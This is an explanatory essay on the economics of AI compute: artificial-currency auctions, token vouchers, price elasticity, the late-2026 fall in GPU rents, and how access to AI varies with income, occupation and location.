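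The committee created an artificial currency called shares. Food banks receive shares in proportion to need, so their budgets are unequal by design. They cannot buy or sell shares for money. Twice each weekday they submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder wins and spends the shares it bid. At midnight Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day, again in proportion to need. A food bank can also bid a negative number and earn shares for taking food that nobody wants.

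To help small food banks, the system lets them borrow shares without interest to bid on a popular load, or bid jointly and split it. The designers chose sealed bids partly because a large food bank could otherwise have paid somebody to watch the screen and bid at the last second. They also set up a committee to hear complaints about unfairness, but it had received none by the time Prendergast wrote.

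Between 2005 and 2011, food banks valued a pound of cereal as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Those with plenty of basic supplies bought small amounts of expensive food, while those short of everything bought large amounts of cheap food. The food banks short of everything received 66 per cent more cheap food and 10 per cent more expensive food than under the old system, partly because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent. The total supply of food rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year. Prendergast doesn't show that the auction caused all of this increase, but food banks did start offering each other about 12 million pounds a year of their own surplus.

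In a separate evaluation, Altmann estimates that the change did as much good as a 32.7 per cent increase in the quantity of food. Most of the gain came from offering many loads at once rather than one after another, so a better queue might have produced some of that gain without any currency. Arnold became one of the auction's keenest users. The auction was still running in November 2025 (Marketplace, 2025).

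### What would carry over to compute

Artificial money could work well for compute that a government has already bought. Suppose a public programme has 50 daytime and 50 overnight GPU-hours for a clinic and a laboratory. The clinic needs answers while patients are in the building, but the laboratory's job can run at any time. An equal quota gives each 25 hours of each kind, and the clinic wastes its overnight hours. With equal budgets of artificial money, the clinic would spend everything on daytime hours and the laboratory would take the cheaper overnight ones, so each could get 50 hours it can use.

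Prendergast thinks the food auction worked because new food arrives every day and the same food banks will be bidding for years, so the loser of one auction can wait for the next. A public data centre also produces new GPU-hours every day, and hospitals and universities would be bidding for years, but a student with a thesis due in May would not. Feeding America can estimate need by counting poor people, but nobody has an equally good measure of how much a hospital needs AI.

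Feeding America's donors do not expect payment, but a company that sells compute does, and it cannot buy chips with shares, the artificial currency that food banks bid with. Somebody therefore has to spend real money on compute before an artificial currency becomes useful, and the auction only improves how people divide that compute.

### Dependence and subsidy

Critics worry that guaranteed AI would tie people to the company that supplies it. To prevent this, Frazier would make tokens redeemable with any certified provider, so that Maria can choose her model "the way she chooses her bank". Switching would still be inconvenient, as it is with banks, because a new AI agent would lack much of the information the old one had gathered over, say, three years of handling someone's affairs. A voucher plan would therefore need rules that let people take their records with them. *A Framework for America's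 AI Future* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would help a little by letting users change agents without losing access to large online platforms.

A related complaint is that the public would be subsidising AI companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, makes this complaint about OpenAI's proposals, in which concern for schools and libraries without access leads directly to requests for public support for energy infrastructure. Most of OpenAI's users already have free access, so under a carelessly designed token floor the public would pay companies for tokens they now give away.

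The Treasury could limit this by paying only for tokens that people redeem beyond existing free tiers. As a buyer for 340 million people, it could also bargain for a price close to cost. But the concentration of the market would weaken its position. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88 per cent of spending on access to models in 2025, according to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Certifying smaller companies and providers of open models would give the Treasury more sellers to choose from.

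### Resale and shrinking allotments

Altman would let people sell their compute, while Feeding America forbids food banks to sell shares for money. Resale turns a voucher into cash, minus the middleman's cut. Someone who has no use for 5 million tokens gains by selling them to a broker for $8, even if the broker then sells them to a trading firm for $10. Resale does no harm if the aim is to raise incomes, though the government could have sent the $10 directly, but it defeats the aim of making sure that people use AI themselves. Allowing people to donate or pool tokens might be a reasonable compromise, since a tenants' group could then combine its members' allotments to fight a landlord.

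A fixed allowance of tokens also shrinks relative to what other people use. OpenAI's heaviest user used about 100,000 tokens a month a little over six years ago, and by June 2026 the record had risen a millionfold, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). If a government had guaranteed everyone 100,000 tokens a month back then, each person's monthly allowance would now be worth 2 cents at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices.

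A millionfold increase in six years is about tenfold a year, the same rate at which Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls. If both figures are right, a voucher fixed in dollars would roughly have kept up with the heaviest user, while one fixed in tokens would have lost nine-tenths of its value relative to that user's consumption every year. But if a shortage pushed prices up, a dollar voucher would buy less when people needed it most. Legislators could instead set the guaranteed minimum as a share of average use per person, but its cost would then be hard to predict.

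### Vouchers when supply cannot grow

Vouchers help people outbid one another, so they may do little except raise prices if the amount of compute is fixed. In the auction of 100 GPU-hours, the trading firm and the software company win at a price of $5 an hour. Suppose the government gives the clinic a voucher worth $4 an hour. The clinic can now bid $6, which is still too low to win, but the price rises to $6. The two winners pay $100 more in total, and the clinic still gets no compute.

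A voucher worth $7 an hour does work, because the clinic can bid $9 and displace the software company. The price then rises to $8. The government spends $350 and the data centre's owner receives $800 instead of $500, but the amount of compute doesn't change. If the owner faced competition and could add hours at $3 each, a voucher worth $1 an hour would be enough and would cost the government $50 in total. The case for vouchers is therefore much stronger when supply is easier to expand.

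A national floor would be large enough for this to matter. The version costed above amounts to 56 trillion tokens a day, nearly twice the daily use that Chinese officials reported for all of China in mid-2025. Much of that would be new demand, since the floor is meant to let people use more AI than they do now. The government could phase the floor in, start with cheap models that need few chips per token, or sign purchase contracts early enough for companies to build the capacity first.

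Feeding America avoids voucher inflation by tying the number of shares to the amount of food. If supply grows by 5 per cent in a year, it issues 5 per cent more shares, so prices stay steady and food banks know what to bid. A public compute programme could copy this rule, and its artificial money would not push up commercial prices. The programme's original purchase of compute hours could still raise them, because it takes those hours off the market.

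## Whether building more ends the shortage

Altman assumes, without saying so, that enough building would make compute so cheap that nobody would have to choose among uses. Prices in 2026 give this assumption mixed support. As Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, tokens became much cheaper during the year while GPUs became more expensive to rent, so cheaper chips can't explain the cheaper tokens. Phillips credits cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In late November some GPU rents fell too, and investors who had worried about a shortage began to worry about a glut.

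### Elasticity and the Jevons effect

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for each task, yet coal consumption had soared. Cheaper power had made many more tasks worth doing. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an economist who sees the same effect in AI.

The Jevons effect, in which using compute more efficiently raises total compute use, occurs only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. This elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose engineers halve the compute needed for an answer, and the price of an answer halves too. If the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as many answers and total compute use rises by 41 per cent. If it is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as many and compute use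 falls by 29 per cent.

Some people conclude that building can never catch up with demand, but this doesn't follow. Jevons was writing about efficiency. A new data centre adds compute, and extra compute lowers the rent as long as nothing else changes. The elasticity determines how far the rent has to fall before somebody wants the extra hours. If the supply doubles, the results are:

| Elasticity | Change in rent | Change in owners' total revenue |
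|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75% | −50% |
| 1 | −50% | None |
| 2 | −29% | +41% |

These numbers pose a problem for anyone who wants to use private money to flood the market with compute. If demand responds weakly to price, compute becomes very cheap, but each expansion shrinks the owners' revenue. If demand responds strongly, each expansion raises revenue, but the rent falls much less. To make compute very cheap and keep investors happy, builders also need their own costs to fall quickly.

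A shortage can also persist because demand grows for reasons other than price, such as better models or new customers. That growth, rather than the Jevons effect, is the main threat to Altman's premise, and it is hard to measure.

### One month of token prices

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79 per cent from October to November, while the average price fell 39 per cent. Spending is quantity multiplied by price, so it changed by a factor of

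1.79 × 0.61 = 1.09

or growth of about 9 per cent. EconoTimes gives 8 per cent, and rounding can account for the difference. Spending had grown 40 per cent the month before.

Dividing 79 by 39 suggests an elasticity of 2, but that shortcut works only for small changes. After a 39 per cent price cut, token use has to rise by 64 per cent just to keep spending level. The formula for large changes uses logarithms:

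ln(1.79) ÷ −ln(0.61) ≈ 1.2

Even this figure assumes that only the price changed. Companies might have used more AI in November at October's prices, because they had found new uses for it or hired more programmers who rely on it. If G is the growth that would have happened anyway and ε is the elasticity, then

1.79 = G × 0.61^(−ε)

which is one equation with two unknowns. Many combinations fit:

| Elasticity | Extra use caused by the lower price | Growth at unchanged prices |
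|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 40% |
| 1 | 64% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 110% | −15% |

The last row is hard to believe because demand was probably not shrinking. The other rows are all possible, but they have very different implications. With an elasticity of 0.5, price cuts reduce total spending, so the industry depends on new demand to pay for its data centres.

The average price also combines the prices of different models, so it can fall even when no model gets cheaper. Suppose customers buy 1 million tokens from an expensive model at $10 per million and 1 million from a cheap one at $1 per million. The next month, at the same prices, they again buy 1 million from the expensive model but 3 million from the cheap one. Token use has doubled, the average price per million has fallen from $5.50 to $3.25, and spending has risen from $11 to $13.

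Something like this probably happened in November. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracked 374 paid models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. 83 per cent of them kept the same price all month, and the rest had 129 price cuts and 123 increases. This count weights popular and obscure models equally, so a few important cuts could still matter. But EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports that in the last full week of the month, use of Chinese models rose 49 per cent and use of American ones fell 27 per cent, and it singles out growth in two cheap Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

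EconoTimes does not name the source of the 79 per cent figure. Two days later, its article *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reported, using OpenRouter's data, that the company's paid token use had risen 39 per cent over the latest four weeks while spending had not grown. This implies that the average price fell 28 per cent. The two reports may cover different weeks or different customers. OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and anything bought directly from an AI company, so they miss much of the market.

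Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, because a small model needs much less hardware than a large one to produce each token. If most of November's growth came from small models, the 79 per cent increase in tokens may have needed only slightly more GPUs.

### How strongly demand responds to price

Economists can estimate an elasticity more reliably when one seller changes its price while everything else stays the same. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared day-to-day prices and sales among companies selling the same model on OpenRouter and found an elasticity just above 1. Some of that response must come from customers switching between sellers of the same model, which adds nothing to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. But developers need months to build products around cheaper AI, and a day-to-day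 comparison would miss those products.

OpenAI's sale from 27 July to 14 August 2026 shows how much switching a price cut can cause. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of the discounted models rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.1-fold. Most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other companies' models. A price cut by one company can therefore cause a large increase in use of its models, even if the same cut across the whole market would raise total use only a little.

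OpenRouter's own elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. The latest figure is much closer to 1, the level at which price cuts leave spending unchanged, than to zero, though Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the measure as getting closer to zero. The 5.5 is not believable as a pure effect of price, since it would mean that a 10 per cent price cut raised use by 78 per cent. Part of the decline may reflect slower growth in demand.

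The same problem affects the figures from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that Ramp's customers used 85 times as many tokens in November 2026 as in January 2025 and spent 29 times as much. He estimates that each 1 per cent price cut increased use by 4.3 per cent, but he attributes all of the growth to the price cuts.

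Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, explains why the true elasticity of demand might be close to 1. He imagines a bank with $2 million approved for AI contract review. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the bank can review ten times as many contracts with the same money, but its head of operations would struggle to justify a bigger budget for a cheaper product. A company that spends exactly up to a fixed cap has an elasticity of 1. Some real companies have set such limits. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

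Dubach also gives the counterargument that when tokens are nearly free, developers build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task. That may have happened in 2025, when, according to the consultancy Bain, token costs halved and use grew by 450 per cent, nearly tripling spending. By November 2026 the pattern had changed. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest, because a fairly cheap model could now do much of their work.

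Tunguz notes, however, that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through channels that Ramp's corporate card data don't cover, and that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 13.6 times what it had been a year earlier.

### Cheap answers and expensive agents

Altman's figure of about a thousandfold fall in AI's cost over 16 months comes from comparing the same hard question on two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-5.4. Independent researchers mostly find slower declines. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which would be about 31-fold in 16 months.

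Costs can fall much faster in single examples. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a set of difficult science questions for 30 cents each. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna did as well less than 18 months later. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives its cost as $0.0004 per question, roughly 725 times less. Altman's thousandfold drop is thus plausible for a well-chosen question but too fast for a general trend.

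Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much slower rate by looking at the advertised prices of thousands of models and adjusting for their quality. Converted to a common yearly rate, the estimates differ by a factor of almost 100:

| Estimate | What got cheaper | Times cheaper after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | One hard answer from OpenAI's models | 178 |
| Demirer and colleagues | The cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | 32 |
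| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given test score | 13 |
| Zhu | Models on sale, adjusted for quality | 2 |

Prices fall at roughly the faster rates for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable model, but a buyer who stays with a familiar supplier may save much less. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generated so many more tokens to work through a problem.

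The best models have become more expensive to use. Dubach cites MIT researchers who found that the cost of running leading models on standard tests rises 3- to 18-fold a year. On one such set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task at its most thorough setting, while its lowest setting uses about a tenth of the tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often need more steps, and the customer pays for those steps each time.

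Altman's premise therefore works well for a fixed list of uses. Someone who in 2024 wanted AI only to summarise letters can now have almost as much as they like. But the list keeps growing, and companies spend most of their money on the expensive uses. Open models account for 19 per cent of the tokens that businesses use but only 4 per cent of the spending, according to figures Dubach cites. A hospital that can afford unlimited summaries may still have to decide which patients' records to have the best model analyse for an hour.

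### GPU rents turn down

GPU rents are a better guide than token prices to whether compute is short. Rents at specialist cloud companies rose 48 per cent in a year, according to Tunguz, and CoreWeave was charging 30 to 50 per cent more for lease renewals. AI companies could still cut token prices because they shrank their models, reused earlier answers and sent easy questions to cheaper models.

In late November, The Information reported a "sudden overhang of supply". *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, summarises the findings, and *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) collects further prices. SpaceX was renting out chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300 and is newer than the H200.

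| What was for rent | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Some advanced Nvidia chips, on contracts of several years | Down 30–40% in a few weeks |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters | From $15–15.50 to $10–12 per GPU-hour |
| B300, on the rental platform Ornn | Down 24% since mid-October |
| H200, on Ornn | Down 16% since early November |
| B200, on Ornn | Down 9% since early November |

EconoTimes reported that the monthly price of a B200 rose 10.9 per cent in November. This need not contradict Ornn's figures, because a price that peaks early in November and then falls can still average more than it did in October. Even after the fall, B200 rents were up 48 per cent since late August, according to Parekh.

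SpaceX's new price is roughly what big customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying, so the cut mostly removed a premium charged to smaller customers. Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said prices were still rising for the large clusters used to train models. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rate.

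财联社 gives two causes, and neither is simply overbuilding. New American export controls left chips in the United States that would otherwise have served Chinese customers from data centres in Asia. Higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres also made AI companies less eager to take chips. A company without a powered building for a GPU will not pay much for one, however much it wants compute.

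### What limits the supply

A working data centre needs chips, memory, electricity and a building, and extra supply of one can't make up for a lack of another. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1.2 gigawatts of compute, enough memory for 1 gigawatt and enough electricity for 0.7. It can run only 0.7 gigawatts, even if it buys more chips, and the extra chips appear on the rental market as a surplus.

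At BlackRock's summit, Altman said people tell him the limit is gas turbines, then electrical transformers, then memory factories, according to Rev's transcript. He thought more skilled tradespeople would help with all of them. TSMC is a bottleneck for chip making, and AI's demand for memory has also raised the price of phones and computers. All of these industries take years to expand. They have seen booms end before, so they have a reason to be careful about building factories for customers who may not come.

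Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle invested $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, by Dubach's count, and money seemed easier to find than the other things they needed to build. According to Tunguz in *There's not enough AI*, Amazon's chief executive said in July that the company would spend $220 billion that year and still not have enough capacity to meet demand. By November borrowing had become more expensive, and Phillips adds that opposition to data centres in that month's elections was likely to raise costs further.

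A hypothetical example suggests that idle machines are a greater danger to builders than high interest rates. A company borrows $50,000 per GPU to pay for the chip and its share of the building, and repays the loan over five years. If the GPU is always rented out, the company needs $1.36 per rented hour to repay the loan at 6 per cent interest, and $1.51 at 10 per cent. If the GPU is rented out only 60 per cent of the time, the company needs $2.26 per rented hour even at the lower rate.

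More chips are coming in any case. In June JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025, Parekh reports. Counting only chips shipped since the start of 2025, the number in existence would grow by 88 per cent in 2027. Including older chips would lower that figure, while adjusting for the greater speed of new ones would raise it. If total spending on chip rental grew more slowly than the supply, rents would have to fall or some chips would stand idle.

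### The fibre-optic glut

American telecommunications companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many believed a claim, spread by the telecoms company WorldCom, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean it was growing more than twelvefold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, worked out that traffic was doubling about once a year. Engineers had meanwhile learned to send many colours of light through a single strand, so each cable could carry far more data. By 2002 only a few per cent of the fibre was carrying any traffic.

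The builders and their lenders lost enormous sums. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. WorldCom went bankrupt that July after admitting to accounting fraud. Shares in Corning, which made much of the fibre, lost about 99 per cent of their value.

People who needed bandwidth benefited greatly. The Indian company VSNL paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost its previous owner, Tyco, more than $2 billion. Cheap connections helped Indian firms sell services to American customers, and later helped companies like YouTube send video to millions of people.

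A bust in AI could deliver cheap compute in the same way. The clinic in the earlier examples could afford only $2 for a GPU-hour that cost $3 to produce. Most of that $3 covers the chip and the building, so a buyer who gets the data centre out of bankruptcy for a fifth of its cost can charge $2 and still make a profit. The lenders would bear the loss. Nobody would build another data centre until rents recovered, so the cheap hours would last only as long as the existing chips.

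Surplus AI chips might not stay useful for very long. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful in 2010, but a GPU is likely to be outdated after five or six years, when newer chips do the same work with much less electricity. The buildings and power connections would last longer, so a compute glut that ended in 2032 would leave later users with some good sites but old machines.

The comparison with fibre also has limits as a prediction. Most of the fibre had never been used, whereas AI companies were turning customers away for much of 2026. And Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have large profits from other businesses that could absorb a loss. The smaller cloud companies look more like the telecoms firms of 2001, because they have borrowed heavily against future rents.

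### A lasting surplus or a pause

One argument for a lasting surplus is that rents have to fall if customers' spending stops growing while the number of chips nearly doubles. Token spending on OpenRouter has already levelled off. Prices for long contracts have also dropped by 30 to 40 per cent, which suggests that buyers expect compute to stay cheaper. The price of a three-to-five-year lease reflects what the buyer thinks compute will be worth over the whole period, so a few bad weeks should barely change it. The head of Featherless AI, which signed such leases, got a smaller discount of 20 per cent from October's average. The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, thinks prices have only begun to fall.

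Those who expect a pause can point to the export controls, which diverted a batch of chips to the United States and might not do so again. They can also point to the unfinished data centres, whose owners will want chips once the buildings have power. Google was processing 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as two years earlier, Dubach notes, and large clusters were still getting more expensive in late November. SpaceX's price cuts may be unusual too, because most of its leases are short and it wants to rent out its chips before newer models arrive in 2027.

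Each view fits a different part of the market. Small clusters and older chips seem to be getting easier to find, while the large clusters needed for training remain scarce. The price data cover only a few weeks, so they don't support a broader conclusion.

Tunguz suggests watching whether GPU rents and token prices converge in 2027, and whether AI companies earn enough gross profit to cover the compute they have already agreed to buy. If the companies don't, they will hand back more servers, and rents could fall even though people still want far more AI than they can pay for. Looser usage limits would be another sign, since OpenAI and Anthropic would probably relax them if they had chips to spare, as Anthropic did when it took over SpaceX's data centre.

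The reason chips sit idle also matters. If they are waiting for electricity, the shortage has moved from chips to power, and making more chips will not end it. If they are installed and running but have no customers, the surplus is real, and rents could fall a long way. An H200 and its share of the cooling draw a little over a kilowatt, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs only about 10 cents an hour. The 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up will be an early test. If SpaceX can rent them out at $5 an hour, many customers were waiting for a slightly lower price. If it has to accept $2, rents may fall enough for the clinic to get its hours sooner than the builders planned.

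## Who gets compute when price decides

Altman argues that scarce AI goes to the rich and that abundance would spread it. Cheaper GPU-hours would help the clinic that has only $2 to spend. But most people never rent a GPU, and for them access to AI can mean being able to use a chatbot at all, the best models, or as much AI as a job requires. Money matters much more for some of these kinds of access than for others.

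Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, draw similar distinctions between the availability, quality and quantity of AI agents. Availability depends on price, but also on language and on knowing how to use an agent. Quality includes the model's intelligence and the agent's speed, reliability and access to outside systems. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents while inequality continues in the most valuable uses.

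### Who uses AI at all

Roughly a billion people use ChatGPT, and most of them pay nothing. Even so, chatbot use rises with income. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that 41 per cent of people with lower incomes used chatbots, compared with 49 per cent of those with middle incomes and 66 per cent of those with upper incomes. Use varied more by age, from 66 per cent of adults under 30 to 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

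In June 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI use by anyone in the household and covered more kinds of AI. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, 40 per cent of people in households with incomes under $25,000 said somebody at home had used AI in the past two months, compared with 77 per cent in households with incomes of $150,000 or more.

Price cannot explain much of this gap, because the basic chatbots are free. Six in ten of the non-users in Pew's survey gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third gave not knowing how. Cost was not one of the five reasons Pew asked about, so the survey can't rule it out. But about seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and a flood of compute would do little to change their minds. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) makes the related point that most people don't know how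 to use free tools well.

The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) reported in August on mounting evidence that AI helps the richest people and cities pull further ahead. Stanford's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI’s benefits* (2026) describes some of the most detailed evidence, a study by three economists of the browsing histories of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. By the end of that period, 16 per cent of households had tried ChatGPT. Households with incomes above $100,000 were much more likely to have tried it, started sooner and were more likely to keep using it, and the gap had widened over time.

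The economists also found that households tended to use ChatGPT around visits to tax or school websites, and spent more of their online time on leisure afterwards. Their time on productive sites stayed about the same, from which the economists infer that they were getting more done. Browsing records don't measure how much a household accomplished, so the evidence that richer households started using ChatGPT sooner is stronger than the evidence on how much they gained.

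AI use also varies with where people live. Axios (2026) reported Microsoft's estimate that 28.4 per cent of working-age adults in Minnesota's metropolitan counties used AI tools, compared with 13.1 per cent in its rural ones. But Fortune (2026) noted that Microsoft's national figures showed AI spreading well beyond San Francisco and the other technology centres. Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude was becoming more even across American states, and calculated that use per person would be equal in two to five years if the trend continued.

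Differences between countries are larger and have lasted longer. In Anthropic's usage data, a country with 1 per cent more income per head has about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per working-age person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. Richer countries also have better internet connections and more office work, so a cheaper subscription might not close the gap.

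Averages also hide how few people may benefit within a poor country. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's data from January 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how much AI saves in labour costs in different occupations. They found that virtually all of the value in developing economies came from a small group of professionals. Claude's users are unusually well off even in the United States, so other AI services may reach a broader public.

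### Who uses which models

Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked Americans in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. Half of American adults live in households with incomes of at least $100,000, and 24 per cent in households with less than $50,000. Comparing these shares with each service's users gives a rough idea of how much more likely a richer adult is to use it. For ChatGPT the calculation is

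(60.3 ÷ 50) ÷ (17.2 ÷ 24) ≈ 1.7

and the results for all six main services are:

| Service | Users with $100,000 or more | Users with under $50,000 | Richer adults' use relative to poorer adults' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 36.5% | 32.1% | 0.5 times |
| Grok | 56.2% | 21.6% | 1.2 times |
| Gemini | 55.9% | 19.6% | 1.4 times |
| ChatGPT | 60.3% | 17.2% | 1.7 times |
| Copilot | 63.7% | 14.6% | 2.1 times |
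| Claude | 79.8% | 6.4% | 6 times |

The figure for Claude is uncertain because only 201 people in the sample used it, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 10. Price is probably not the main reason for the high ratio, since Claude has a free version and is popular with programmers, who tend to be well paid. Meta AI is built into apps that people already have, which may explain why it is the only one of the six that poorer adults use more than richer adults do.

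Few people of any income pay for AI themselves. Consumer Edge, a company that analyses card spending, found that in early 2026 between 2.4 and 3.7 per cent of consumers in each income group below $150,000 paid for it, compared with about 5 per cent above that level. The share had roughly doubled in every group within a year. A $20-a-month subscription costs 1 per cent of a $24,000 income but only 0.16 per cent of a $150,000 one, so the difference in take-up is smaller than one might expect.

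Many people get a better model through their job instead. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 people who used AI for work, a third relied on a service their employer provided, half used their own subscription or none, and 11 per cent did both. Epoch AI found that people with employer-paid subscriptions were far more likely to use AI for work than people on free plans. This is unsurprising, since employers buy subscriptions for that purpose, but it means a good job can bring access to a better model.

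The best models have also become more expensive. Tunguz notes that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, and that the equivalent price of Google's top Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. But older abilities soon become cheap, and Luna matched o3 in less than 18 months. Poor users may therefore be a year or two behind rich ones rather than permanently shut out. This supports Altman's claim that abundance spreads AI, as long as the delay does little harm.

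### How much people and firms can use

The widest gaps are in quantity. O'Malley, who runs out of tokens on ChatGPT's $20 plan, could get five times as many for $100. The price per token is the same, so only his budget limits how many he gets. Even Uber's cost-saving cap of $1,500 a month per employee is 75 times what he pays. Fortune (2026) reported that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, said compute for his team cost far more than its employees did.

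Asia Times (2026) argued that an engineer with unlimited AI agents is in a different profession from one who keeps hitting a usage cap, and that firms with large AI budgets are building a permanent lead. The first claim may be true for some kinds of programming. It is harder to believe that the lead will be permanent, because Uber and other heavy users have already started to economise.

Adding agents doesn't always improve the work. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which performance on complex tasks improved as researchers added agents, especially on the hardest tasks. They also cite studies in which very similar agents soon began to repeat one another. A firm with 1,000 agents may get much less than ten times the benefit of a firm with 100, unless it has enough varied work for them and people who can check the results.

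Between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and larger ones were still more likely to use it, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. A much larger share of workers, 55 per cent, said in March 2026 that they had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Both figures can be right because most businesses are small, large firms employ many people, and some workers use AI that their employer hasn't bought.

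AI use at work also varies with education. In the March survey, 46 per cent of workers with a degree had used AI at work to summarise, translate or interpret information, compared with 16 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. The Washington Times (2026) reported a larger gap in a Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, in which people with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use generative AI at work as those with only a high school diploma. Much of the gap reflects the kinds of jobs people do, since a roofer has fewer documents to summarise than a lawyer, whatever tokens cost.

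### The token divide

In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that falling prices alone will not close this emerging gap. Broadband offers some support for his view. Frazier, who founded a charity to help people get online, points out that millions of Americans are still on the wrong side of the digital divide, decades after the internet became an ordinary consumer product.

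Simple arithmetic also supports Wheeler. Suppose tokens cost $2 per million, and a poorer household spends $2 a month on them while a richer one spends $200. They get 1 million and 100 million tokens a month. If the price falls to 20 cents and their budgets stay the same, they get 10 million and 1 billion. The richer household still gets 100 times as many, and the difference has grown from 99 million to 990 million.

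But the poorer household now has ten times as much AI as before. If 10 million tokens are enough for everything it wants to do, it has no reason to mind the other household's billion. A defender of abundance can say that the goal was to make sure people had enough, not to equalize their token use. This is a good answer for many purposes, but it fails when the two households use their tokens against each other.

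### When both sides get more

Economists call a good positional if its value to the owner depends on having more of it than other people. Compute could be positional in a lawsuit, where each side wants a better argument than its opponent's. Suppose a landlord has $180 to spend on AI for an eviction case and the tenant has $20. Compute costs $2 an hour, so they buy 90 hours and 10 hours. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total hours:

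tenant's chance = tenant's hours ÷ (tenant's hours + landlord's hours)

The tenant has a 10 per cent chance. If new data centres halve the price to $1, both sides double their compute, the tenant to 20 hours and the other side to 180, and the tenant's chance is still 10 per cent. Price affects both sides equally in this model, so the tenant's chance depends only on the two budgets.

| Situation | Landlord's hours | Tenant's hours | Tenant's chance |
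|---|---|---|---|
| Compute costs $2 an hour | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Compute costs $1 an hour | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| $1 an hour, and the tenant gets 80 free hours | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| $1 an hour, and the court limits each side to 20 hours | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Giving the tenant free hours helps, which is part of the case for a token floor. Limiting both sides helps more and saves the landlord $160. Courts already limit the length of written arguments, but checking how much compute a lawyer used to prepare one would be much harder.

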